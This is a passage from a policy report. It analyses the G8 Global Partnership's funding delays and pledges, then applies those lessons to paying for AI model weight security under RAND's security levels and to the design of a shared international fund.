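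The two sides signed a protocol on liability in 2006, but it became law only in 2011, after they had resolved other disagreements about the programme in 2010. Liability therefore accounts for about three years of the delay, and other causes account for the remaining five. By the time the protocol took effect, the ten-year pledge had about a year left.

### Why submarines went better

By the end of 2010 Russia had dismantled 117 of the 120 decommissioned submarines in its north-west and 73 of the 78 in its far east, according to the G8 figures that Akbulut reports. That is 96% of the submarines, compared with about half of the chemical weapons.

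Foreign donors can claim only part of the credit. In mid-2005 Russia reported that it had already dismantled 115 submarines, and foreigners were helping with only six of the 32 then in the yards. But the work donors funded moved quickly. In July 2004 Canada hired a Russian shipyard to dismantle three submarines for C$24.4 million. Within about a year the yard had removed the fuel from all three and dismantled two. Canada ordered the dismantling of three more in March 2005, before the first group was finished.

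The submarine work was easy to divide. A donor could pay for one submarine, a complete job, for about C$8 million, and a problem with one did not delay the next. Shchuch'ye needed about 100 buildings and structures, and engineers had to test and calibrate roughly 1,000 processes before the plant could destroy any shells, so a donor that had paid for 90% of it had bought nothing usable.

Canada did not need to find a builder or design a plant, because the shipyards already existed and had done the work before. Russia wanted the submarines gone, and there was no argument about what would happen afterwards, because a scrapped hull cannot go back to sea. At Mayak, the Americans insisted on continuing inspections because stored plutonium could be reused in a bomb.

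Submarine projects also met the usual obstacles. Disagreements over access slowed Japan's work in the far east, and Italy's submarine money was held up in the Senate. The difference was that several donors were paying for the same kind of work at once, so Canada, Britain and Norway could carry on while Italy and Japan waited.

### Two ways round the bottleneck

Large donors, like small ones, could fund work through another donor's treaty. In November 2003 Canada signed a memorandum with Britain and put C$33 million into an 18-kilometre railway at Shchuch'ye, which Britain would build under its own treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative added $1 million, in particular for a bridge. By 2005 Britain was also handling money from the Netherlands, New Zealand and other donors. This suited Russia too, since its officials had to deal with one government instead of six.

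Piggybacking still required some paperwork. For each new contributor, Britain sent Russia a diplomatic note to confirm that the British agreement covered the money, and British officials complained that replies took a long time. Piggybacking also shortened only the legal step. Eighteen months after the memorandum, Canada had paid C$4.1 million of its C$33 million, and Britain had yet to choose a Russian subcontractor for the railway. A partner also has to wait when the host is delayed, as Australia did while it waited for Japan to start work on a submarine.

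The second remedy was a pooled fund, the Northern Dimension Environmental Partnership, whose managers at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ran the projects for all the donors. In the 2005 annex, France and the European Union each list €40 million for it, Canada C$32 million and Britain £10 million. With the Nordic countries' contributions and a small German one, the total is about €150 million.

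The fund was slow to choose projects because its committee first commissioned a master plan for the whole of north-west Russia. The plan was sensible, because several governments were working along the same coast and could easily have duplicated or contradicted one another's work. France expected the plan to improve coordination at Gremikha, an old submarine base that France was helping to clean up.

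But the fund also made delays harder to see, as with Britain's contribution, because a government recorded its payment when it transferred the money, possibly years before work began. To find out whether the money was being spent, an observer had to read the bank's accounts as well as the donor's.

Pooling did not avoid the legal problem either. Governments negotiated the common terms for this kind of nuclear clean-up in a separate multilateral agreement, which took from 1999 to 2003, and tax was one of the disputed points. But once the agreement was in place, several donors could use it instead of each negotiating its own.

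### Who was to blame

The donors and Russia gave different explanations for the delays.

| Subject | Donors' account | Russia's account |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Parliaments will not pay for work that nobody can inspect | Foreign inspectors at weapons sites endanger national security |
| Liability | Contractors need protection from all claims (the American position) | Russia should not pay for harm that someone causes deliberately |
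| Priorities | Russia steers money away from nuclear and biological security | Chemical weapons and submarines are urgent, and the treaty sets a deadline |
| Money | Russia should pay more itself, as some members urged in the G8's 2004 report | Donors have not provided enough, in Kobyakov and Orlov's view |
| Changes to projects | Russia uses new technical demands to shift costs to donors, as Pentagon officials told GAO | Plants in Russia must meet Russian safety rules |

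Both sides were partly right about money. Russia raised its yearly spending on chemical weapons destruction from about $16 million in 2000 to almost $400 million in 2005, which weakens the donors' complaint. But the increase came late, and until October 2005 Russia had no approved plan for destroying its whole stockpile by the treaty's extended deadline of 2012.

The European Union's senior non-proliferation official, Annalisa Giannella, blamed Russia. She told Wintrol that the difficulties there "do not encourage us to envisage more projects". Russian obstruction can explain why every donor was slow, but they all faced the same ministries, Duma and tax code, so it cannot easily explain why Canada had paid nearly two-thirds of its pledge by 2010 and Italy about a tenth. The comparison is a little unfair to Italy, which had planned to build a whole chemical weapons destruction plant, while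 Canada mostly paid into other countries' projects or funded submarine dismantling contracts one at a time. But Italy could also have chosen simpler projects.

Laura Holgate, who had managed threat reduction programmes for the Clinton administration, blamed the donors, arguing that they did not really feel threatened by badly guarded weapons abroad and would have done "a lot more a lot faster" if they had. Her explanation fits Japan and France fairly well, but it fits the United States less well, since American leaders described terrorists with such weapons as the gravest danger they faced. Yet Flournoy found that American projects had mostly not accelerated by 2005, three years after Kananaskis, and the US government let the plutonium project stand idle rather than accept Russia's exception on liability.

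## Judging the 2011 extension and the years since

When the ten-year pledge ended in June 2012, the allies had fallen well short of their half. The G8 leaders had already extended the partnership at their May 2011 summit in Deauville, France, without setting an end date, a funding total or national shares. Judging the years since then means piecing together national budgets, membership lists and yearly project reports, all of which have gaps.

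### How the G8 dropped the number

Before the Heiligendamm summit in June 2007, according to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*, American officials lobbied the other G8 members to endorse a second "10 plus 10 over 10", in which the United States would pledge another $10 billion for the decade after 2012 and the other seven governments would match it. The leaders concentrated on climate change and other subjects instead. They praised the partnership as a "unique and successful joint effort" but conceded that they had to cooperate more efficiently. The timing was poor, because France and Italy had paid little of their first pledges and had little reason to make new ones.

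The G8 widened the partnership before agreeing to extend it. At Heiligendamm, the leaders encouraged members to help other countries carry out United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires every state to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2008, at Toyako in Japan, they agreed to add new donors and recipients anywhere in the world, case by case.

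Canada chaired the G8 in 2010 and worked for an extension, but the leaders did not agree on one at that year's Muskoka summit. They called for more members and identified priorities for future work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Global Partnership Revamped in 2012*, Germany feared that governments would struggle to keep paying after the recession, and it expected that smaller projects would make it harder to tell whether donors had spent their money well. The effect of a training course for border guards, for example, is much harder to measure than whether a shipyard has cut up a submarine.

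At Deauville the members declared they had largely met the Kananaskis priorities in Russia. That was a generous assessment, since Russia had destroyed only about half of its chemical weapons by the end of 2010. They agreed to concentrate on nuclear and radiological security, biological security, work with weapons scientists and help with Resolution 1540. They promised to keep contributing, but each government would decide how much. This probably made it easier for Germany to agree, because it no longer had to name a sum it might fail to pay.

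### The two governments that named a sum

The United States pledged another $10 billion for 2012 to 2022, subject to congressional approval. This matched its 2002 pledge, but inflation had reduced its value to about $7.8 billion in 2002 dollars.

There seems to be no published total of American payments against this pledge, and the yearly totals in the Global Partnership's *GP Annex* allow only a rough test. To pay $10 billion over ten years, the United States had to spend about $1 billion a year. But all reporting members together listed $534 million in projects for 2019, $669 million for 2020 and $477 million for 2021. Either the United States was well behind an even pace in those years or it left much of its work out of the lists. Because reporting was patchy, its delivery rate is unknown.

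Canada's record is much clearer. In 2012 the government approved C$367 million for the five years from April 2013, or C$73.4 million a year. That was about a quarter less than the average of C$100 million a year it had pledged for the first decade. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, checked the early spending in its *Evaluation of the Global Partnership Program* (2016) and later assessed the programme's successor. The table combines the two sets of figures.

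| Budget years (April to March) | Budget | Spent | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | C$73.4 million | C$46.3 million | 63% |
| 2014–15 | C$73.4 million | C$42.4 million | 58% |
| 2018–19 to 2023–24 | C$554.6 million | C$549.8 million | 99% |

The budget in the last row leaves out the programme's running costs, which the first two rows include.

Canada had the money in 2013, but officials could not get projects approved. Between August 2011 and February 2015 the programme's staff drew up 160 proposals, and the ministry approved 59. Managers could not predict whether or when the ministry would approve a proposal, so staff wrote proposals worth one and a half times their budget, hoping enough would be approved. They also could not commit money at international meetings, which damaged Canada's credibility with its partners. The programme had expected administration to take 8.6% of its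 spending, but because so little money was going to projects, the share was 17.9% in 2014–15.

Even if Canada had spent its whole budget in each of the next three years, it would have delivered about C$309 million by March 2018, or 84% of the C$367 million. It would have needed a larger budget in the later years to reach the full sum.

After 2018 the shortfall almost disappeared. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025), conducted by consultants, found that the renamed programme had spent nearly all the money it received. Its regular budget was still C$73.4 million a year, so a change in the approval process is a more likely explanation than a change in funding.

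The C$549.8 million includes some spending that was not threat reduction in the partnership's sense. About C$35 million went to work on conventional weapons, which the partnership does not cover, such as clearing landmines. Another C$90 million went to a single Covid-19 project in 2020–21. Without these, Canada spent about C$425 million in six years, or C$71 million a year. The regular budget has never risen with inflation, so it has bought less every year.

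Canada's experience also bears on Germany's doubt about small projects. In January 2013 a Canadian official told the Arms Control Association that such concerns had "largely abated" because new projects were achieving "measurable results". Three years later his own ministry's evaluators found that only 10% of the project documents they reviewed linked the planned work to an expected outcome. For example, Canada had paid for equipment to detect radioactive material at border posts, and had detailed plans for buying and running it but none for finding out what it achieved. The evaluators saw results where Canada had concentrated its money or worked through international organisations, such as in helping to destroy chemical weapons in Syria and Libya.

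### The reforms of 2012 and the break with Russia

The United States chaired the partnership in 2012 and changed how it worked. Until then, countries outside the G8 had usually attended two of the four meetings held each year. Jenkins, the American coordinator, invited them to every meeting, made the meetings longer and brought in international organisations such as the Food and Agriculture Organization. The members set up sub-groups on biological security, on recruiting new members and on regional training centres, and approved two more on chemical and nuclear security. They also chose two joint "flagship" projects in biological security, one of which dealt with the remaining laboratory stocks of rinderpest, a cattle disease eradicated in 2011.

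Britain took over as chair in 2013 and tried to match projects with donors directly. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013) describes the nuclear security sub-group's first "matchmaking" event, held that June. Organisations submitted more than 100 project proposals, and by October members were discussing about 15% of them and five were close to starting. The biological security group did better, with well over $40 million in new funding during the year. These sums were small beside the hundreds of millions that single donors had committed to Russian projects.

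Some officials doubted that coordination was enough. One told Heyes, the former British programme director, that the partnership was "in danger of becoming just an advocacy group". Another asked why it needed new sub-groups for subjects that international bodies already covered. Heyes, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2013, thought the critics were too impatient, since some donors had taken three or four years to set up their programmes in Russia.

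In December 2013 the British minister responsible, Hugh Robertson, wished Russia success as the next chair. Russia never completed its term, because the other leaders suspended it from the G8, which became the G7 again, after it annexed Crimea in March 2014. The Global Partnership's *GPWG Annual Project Report (2018)* does not list Russia as a member.

Russia's departure took little money away from the other members' work, because Russia had spent its funds on disposing of its own weapons and submarines. Most partners also considered their work in Russia nearly complete by 2013, although Norway and Sweden still wanted to help with nuclear clean-up near their borders.

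The political effect was larger. Russia could no longer block changes in priorities, so members could move to other subjects more easily. The London think tank Chatham House, on the page for its *Evaluation of the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials*, dates the rise of biological security on the partnership's agenda to 2014. The partnership had already begun to move in that direction with the Deauville decision three years earlier, so the break with Russia probably sped up the change.

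### Whether pledges keep newcomers away

A senior official from a G8 country gave Heyes the main argument for dropping fixed pledges, which was that some countries would stay out if joining seemed to require promising a specific sum. Heyes agreed and added that the new projects would often need expertise as much as money. Jenkins said that membership did not require a financial commitment. In 2012 the recruitment group identified 18 countries to approach.

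Membership did grow. The White House's *2012 Nuclear Security Summit Deliverable* (2012) lists 24 partners in March 2012, counting Russia and the European Union. There were 27 by the end of 2013 and 31, without Russia, by 2018. Eight countries joined over that period: Mexico, the Philippines, Hungary, Chile, Georgia, Jordan, Portugal and Spain.

Eighteen members reported projects for the 2018 list, and Spain was the only one of these eight newcomers among them. The others may have contributed in ways the list does not cover, and some joined partly because they were possible recipients. Britain welcomed this in 2013 as a move away from dividing members into donors and recipients. Still, removing the pledge brought in several members who offered a regional perspective but very little money.

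The first decade also gives reason to doubt that pledges had kept any country out, since Poland and the Czech Republic had each joined by paying for a small project. A pledge might have deterred a country that expected to receive help, but the members could have exempted such countries and still asked rich ones to pledge a specific amount.

The argument against dropping pledges is that no one can calculate a delivery rate without a pledged sum. Canada's shortfall in 2013 and 2014 came to light because its government had approved a fixed budget for fixed years. Germany, Japan, France and Italy made no comparable partnership pledge after 2012, so their later spending can only be compared with what they spent before. Those four had also paid slowly in the first decade, and France and Italy had clearly missed their targets. The governments that gained most from not pledging sums were therefore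 established members with poor records, and concern for newcomers gave them a respectable reason not to pledge.

A pledge is no guarantee of payment, as France's record shows, but it does let outsiders see when a government has fallen short.

### Reading the yearly totals

Since there are no pledges to check, the best evidence is the total value of the projects that members report each year. The Global Partnership's website has totals from 2018 onward, so there are no comparable figures for the first six years of the extension. The table gives each year's average value per reporting member and per project.

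| Year | Members reporting | Projects | Total value | Per reporting member | Per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 295 | $1.1 billion | $61 million | $3.7 million |
| 2019 | not stated | 182 | $534 million | not known | $2.9 million |
| 2020 | 14 | 245 | $669 million | $48 million | $2.7 million |
| 2021 | 10 | 181 | $477 million | $48 million | $2.6 million |
| 2022 | 17 | 282 | $2.1 billion | $124 million | $7.4 million |
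| 2023 | 25 | 319 | $2.0 billion | $80 million | $6.3 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 424 | $1.92 billion | $107 million | $4.5 million |
| 2025 | 15 | 344 | $3.13 billion | $209 million | $9.1 million |

The total fell by 29% between 2020 and 2021, but the sum per reporting member hardly changed, so the drop of four in the number of members sending in a list can explain the whole fall. Between 2018 and 2020, the number of reporting members and the sum per member each fell by about 22%, so missing reports account for roughly half of that decline.

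Dividing by the number of members is a crude correction because it treats every member as the same size. The 13 members that reported nothing in 2018 included Chile, Georgia, Ireland and the Philippines, and adding them would probably have changed the total very little. A missing list from the United States or Germany would change it enormously, and Germany's may be missing from the $1.92 billion figure. The partnership has posted two versions of its 2024 annex, one with "incl. Germany and EU" in its file name. The other evidently left out these two donors, which are among the largest, and it is unclear which version the figure comes from.

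The partnership's yearly totals are a poor guide to Canada's spending, which its own ministry tracked throughout. The partnership's total more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2022, while Canadian spending rose by about 5% between the corresponding budget years, from C$84.0 million to C$87.9 million. In the year to March 2021, when the partnership's total was low, Canada spent C$167 million because of the Covid-19 money.

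The additional reports alone cannot explain the jump in 2022. At the 2021 average, seventeen members would have listed about $810 million, but they listed $2.1 billion. The rest of the increase could be new spending after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, or large donors returning after a year without reports. The average project was nearly three times as large as in 2021, which suggests a few very large entries, but either explanation could account for those.

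The "value" members list for a project is also a problem, because it is usually the whole budget, however many years that covers. The 2018 report includes €10 million for a network of epidemic response teams in Africa that was to run until 2022, and ¥2.3 billion (about $21 million) for a Japanese project at a medical research institute in Congo that had begun in 2017. Sweden gave only its spending for 2018, and Japan entered one training programme as a contribution in kind, with no sum. If members list the same five-year budget in every annex, the African network would be counted five times, for a total of €50 million. The eight yearly totals add up to $11.9 billion, but that sum is a very poor measure of how much governments paid.

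Members also still decide for themselves what counts as Partnership spending. Sweden's 2018 entries include about €1.4 million for an insect research centre in Kenya. The centre studies disease-carrying insects as part of a mission that also covers poverty and food supply. Such work may well help to stop an epidemic, but it is very different from guarding plutonium.

Exchange rates also continue to distort the figures. Between 2024 and 2025, the total rose by 63% in dollars but by 43% in euros, from €1.85 billion to €2.64 billion. About a third of the growth in dollars came from the fall of the dollar.

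### Ukraine and the chairs of 2025 and 2026

Ukraine was at first only a recipient but is now a member that reports its own projects. The safety of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian forces attacked, has been a central concern for the partnership since 2022 (Davenport, 2026, *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*). In 2025 members paid to protect Ukrainian nuclear facilities and to train police to catch nuclear smugglers. They also funded work to counter the threat from Russia's use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Many of the same governments had earlier spent years helping Russia destroy its chemical weapons.

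Between 2018 and 2024, Ukraine received 12% of the Canadian programme's payments, or about C$65 million, more than any other country. Part of that money funded conventional weapons work outside the partnership.

Canada, which chaired the partnership in 2025, counted 344 projects carried out by members in 158 countries that year. Nearly half dealt with nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 with biological threats and 56 with chemical ones. In its Global Partnership farewell message, Canada announced a permanent coordination unit, because the chair changes every January and each new one had tended to start afresh. The Working Group, which met four or five times a year in the first decade, now meets twice, according to the Global Partnership's *How we work*.

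Canada and Britain, two of the partnership's most active donors, also paid for an evaluation by Chatham House, which delivered it in February 2026. The evaluators looked at 13 projects or groups of projects out of the thousands since 2002. According to the Global Partnership's published summary, they concluded that the partnership had played a "decisive role" in reducing the risks it was set up to address. Their criticisms may be more informative than that verdict, because the sample was small and the donors funded the evaluation. The evaluators found that some members did not treat the partnership as a priority, as their attendance at meetings showed. They also thought that it depended too heavily on a few donors and a few committed individuals, while other members were passive.

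France took over in January 2026. Its aims for the year were to act on the evaluation, recruit members and make the partnership better known. In a welcome statement (Global Partnership, 2026), the French team called the partnership a forum for "burden-sharing" but did not propose any shares or a target.

The evaluators' worry about depending on a few donors matters most for the United States, historically the largest of them. American representatives attended the Working Group's meeting in Paris from 11 to 13 February 2026, according to the ISTC (2026), an intergovernmental centre that supports civilian work by former weapons scientists. Their attendance is not evidence about American funding. The record total for 2025 could also hide an American cut, because the published figure is not broken down by donor and other governments may have given more. The last American pledge ran only to 2022.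 Unless Washington has made a new one, it could halve its contribution without breaking a promise.

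## Establishing what AI weight security costs and who pays now

The Global Partnership's members paid to guard weapons in other countries because a theft there could have led to an attack anywhere. *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar argument about the most capable AI models, which could speed up cyberattacks or help cause new pandemics if criminals stole them. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that make it work, so anyone who copies them has the model. Weight security means the measures that stop people from stealing or leaking the weights.

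### Why a theft in one country matters to others

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards.

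Unlike a stolen warhead, which police might recover, stolen weights can be copied without limit, and nobody can recall the copies. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

If several companies or governments hold the same weights, those weights are only as safe as the worst-guarded copy, just as Hirshleifer's island is only as safe as the lowest part of its dyke. A government therefore has a reason to care how well data centres in other countries are guarded. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based partly on interviews with cyber and hardware security experts, predicts that power shortages and slow permits will push many new data centres outside the West, where they will be easier to attack.

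The other reason for public money is that companies have too little incentive to protect the rest of us. Sella Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, gives two explanations in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A company bears only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

There are good arguments against spending too much on securing weights alone. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without the weights through distillation, which means sending the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises an advisory in which three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Weight security does nothing to stop distillation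 and little to protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee could pass on some of these ideas in a short conversation.

The threat to weights is also still mostly a prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because companies can keep breaches quiet. IAPS reports that most AI companies were not required to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023.

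### RAND's five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The lowest, SL1, should stop amateurs. Each higher level adds measures to all those of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Good current practice across the company, with weights on a few monitored systems |
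| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Guarded data centres, tighter control over who can reach the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, physical limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

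RAND's security levels are judgements, not guarantees. RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system can. The 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

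Spending a lot on one kind of protection does not make up for neglecting another. A strong fence does not stop a bribed employee, and a thief can avoid the protection around one copy of the weights by stealing a less secure copy. Their size makes the weights easier to protect. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them, and moving them out unnoticed takes time.

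The five levels were still the common standard in 2026, but other documents have added detail. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 specific controls for SL3 that a company could introduce within six to twelve months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for SL5 by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

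The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. An attacker can target any holder of a set of weights, so every holder would have to prepare for an operation of that size.

Whether anyone could build an SL5 site today depends on its purpose. In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that builders could use proven technology to make SL5 centres for running trained models. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, not general use. Training new models under SL5 is harder, and Thiergart and colleagues were unsure whether developers could still spread a training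 run over several distant sites.

### What the protection costs

Published estimates of the cost are scarce. Nevo wrote that building full-scale SL5 data centres would take "tens of billions" of dollars, which is at least as much as the G8's $20 billion pledge. He didn't say how many sites this would buy or how he reached the figure.

His figure also seems to include the full cost of data centres that companies would build in some form anyway, not only the extra cost of securing them. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the average construction cost of a data centre at about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, citing the property firm JLL. A 1,000-megawatt centre would therefore cost about $10.7 billion before chips, and two or three of them would reach "tens of billions" without any special security. A government that paid this bill would mostly be buying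 computing capacity. The same problem of additionality made the American share of the 2002 pledge hard to judge.

The extra cost of security has several parts.

| Component | What it includes | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites | Shielded rooms, controlled entrances, alarms | Mostly one-off |
| Hardware | Chips that keep data encrypted, secure network equipment | Design is one-off, but purchases recur as chips age |
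| Staff | Guards, background checks, monitoring, a larger security team | Recurring |
| Testing | Specialists who try to break in, outside reviews | Recurring |
| Slower research | Delays in approving code and moving data, idle computers | Recurring for as long as the protection is in force |

IAPS notes that sites cost less if designers include the protection from the start, and that some measures can't be added later. The SL5 draft calls for rooms without windows, shielding against electronic eavesdropping and double-doored entrances that admit only authorised people.

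Delays from security work could cost more than the work itself. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2026) estimated that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime. They were studying competition between countries for data centres, but a company that opens late because it is waiting for shielded rooms loses the same revenue. In an invented example, security adds 10%, or $107 million, to the construction cost of such a centre and delays its opening by three months. If the cost of delay is proportional to its length, the delay costs another $125 million.

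The SL5 draft calls for chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips don't fully meet that standard, so AI developers have to persuade chip makers to change designs years in advance, and presumably pay for the changes through the price of the chips.

Staff costs would be permanent. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest internal clearance could enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorised people would always have to be there. Visitors, including suppliers' technicians, would need an escort. A company would have to keep vetting its cleared employees for as long as they had access. Private employers may not be able to vet people as thoroughly as a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues left open whether governments would have to help.

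The cost of slower research is the hardest to measure, and RAND's experts disagreed about it more than anything else. Some insisted that a company had to cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about physical limits on how fast data can leave a system, which some considered cheap and very effective and others useless and severely disruptive. In response to the first dispute, RAND proposed letting researchers work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, so that more people could use them safely.

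Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. Colleagues would have to test and approve each program first. Large transfers between secure sites would use encrypted physical media instead of a network. Investigating a suspected breach can also mean stopping expensive computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes. None of these burdens appears on an invoice, so a company could easily exaggerate them when asking for a subsidy.

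### Who pays in 2026

AI developers pay for most weight security, and each decides how much to spend. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to protect its more capable models from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The policy did not cover states that target the company with new techniques, though Anthropic expected to need protection against them later. Other developers have made no public security commitments.

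Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and said no leading developer had reached that standard.

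Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should be required to do more. The argument for making them pay is stronger than it was for Russia, which could not afford the work. American data centre operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to IAPS. They lack a reason to spend the money on security, and a legal duty could give them one without a subsidy. Nuclear power, chemicals and health care already have security rules, which RAND researchers found the authorities had introduced because they did not trust market forces to provide enough protection.

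But governments have things companies can't buy, such as classified information about attackers and the legal power to vet employees. Rosen wanted the American government to share its threat assessments and expertise. Much of a government's contribution might therefore be in kind, which is harder to count than cash, as the Global Partnership found with Japan's training courses.

American public support has so far consisted mostly of advice and standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on securing AI data centres in 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard. In June, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) criticised the lack of a federal agency responsible for leading the response to an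 attack on a data centre.

Charities and their donors have paid for some of the groundwork. RAND financed its 2024 work on security levels with gifts from its supporters, and its 2026 studies with its own income, gifts and philanthropic grants. The SL5 Task Force operates inside a charity. The companies also support the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading developers work together on security.

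Larger public programmes are still proposals. Nevo wants the Defense or Energy Department to build small trial sites, then large ones that the government would own and companies would help run. IFP, the think tank that published his essay, wants Congress to give NIST's centre for testing AI at least $84 million a year. The money would pay for the centre's wider work on AI, not for guarding weights.

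### Laws, accords and treaty proposals

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Because the duty falls on these companies, they also bear the cost. The article does not use RAND's levels to define "adequate".

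The United States relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order aimed to strengthen cyber defences but did not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Companies later agreed to a framework that lets the government review leading models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers weight security.

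On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. These commitments concern how the models behave, including whether they hack other systems. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and the four commitments don't mention weight theft or public money.

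The accord could still become a basis for security rules. The companies promised to meet and set common standards, and they accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass their audits with very different levels of protection.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI versions of the UN's nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It starts with national laws that would require companies to tell their government how they protect weights, with stricter requirements as models became more capable. At SL4 and SL5, companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies. That would make each government responsible for the developers it hosts, which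 suits the United States but does little for a country that has large data centres and weak security services.

None of these laws, accords and proposals creates a multilateral fund for weight security. Nevo's plan, the closest to a publicly funded programme, is a proposal for the United States to pay for American sites.

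## Planning a shared fund for AI weight security from this record

An official designing a shared fund for weight security would face most of the choices the G8 faced at Kananaskis. The leaders put off some of those choices, which caused many of the delays in Russia, so the official should settle as many as possible before any government names a sum.

### Who may receive help

The Global Partnership began with one recipient, Russia, but other countries could apply. The G8 (2005) counted Ukraine as a member from 2004 and reported that its British chair had approached nine more former Soviet states about joining. Each had to confirm formally that it met the 2002 conditions and describe in detail the projects it wanted. By 2010 none of the nine had joined.

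The project list is worth copying because it makes applicants work out what they need. A shared fund should not copy the consensus rule, which gave Russia a veto, because recipients need a say over their own projects but should not be able to veto anyone else's.

A fund for weight security would have three kinds of applicant: governments that host data centres they can't protect well, small developers and public laboratories, and the leading AI companies. Grants to the leading companies would be the worst use of the money, since those companies can afford their own security. Governments could still help them in kind.

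The fund should also choose its projects by model rather than by site, because a model's weights are only as safe as their worst-guarded copy. The money would do more if the fund protected every copy of one model before moving on to the next, although diplomats will want to give every applicant something.

Sometimes the cheapest option is for the developer to keep its weights out of badly guarded sites. The official should rule this out before paying to secure one.

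### What counts as a contribution

The G8 counted any money paid after the summit, and about half of its eventual total was spending that the United States had already planned. Some questions stayed open for years, including how to treat work in countries such as Iraq, Libya and Albania. Some members wanted to pay for this work on top of the $20 billion, and others wanted to keep it out of the partnership (G8, 2004). They agreed to discuss it further, and the United States later counted such work.

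A stricter rule would count money only when a government pays it, and only the part above what that government already spent on the same work, measured, for example, by its average over the three years before the fund began. The recipient's own spending and help in kind would each go in a separate column. Donors would value help in kind at what it cost them, not at what they thought it was worth.

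The largest donor might refuse to join a fund that counts only new spending, since that rule would have given Washington almost no credit in 2002. Publishing two totals, one with existing spending and one without, would let the largest donor keep its credit and show everyone else how much was new.

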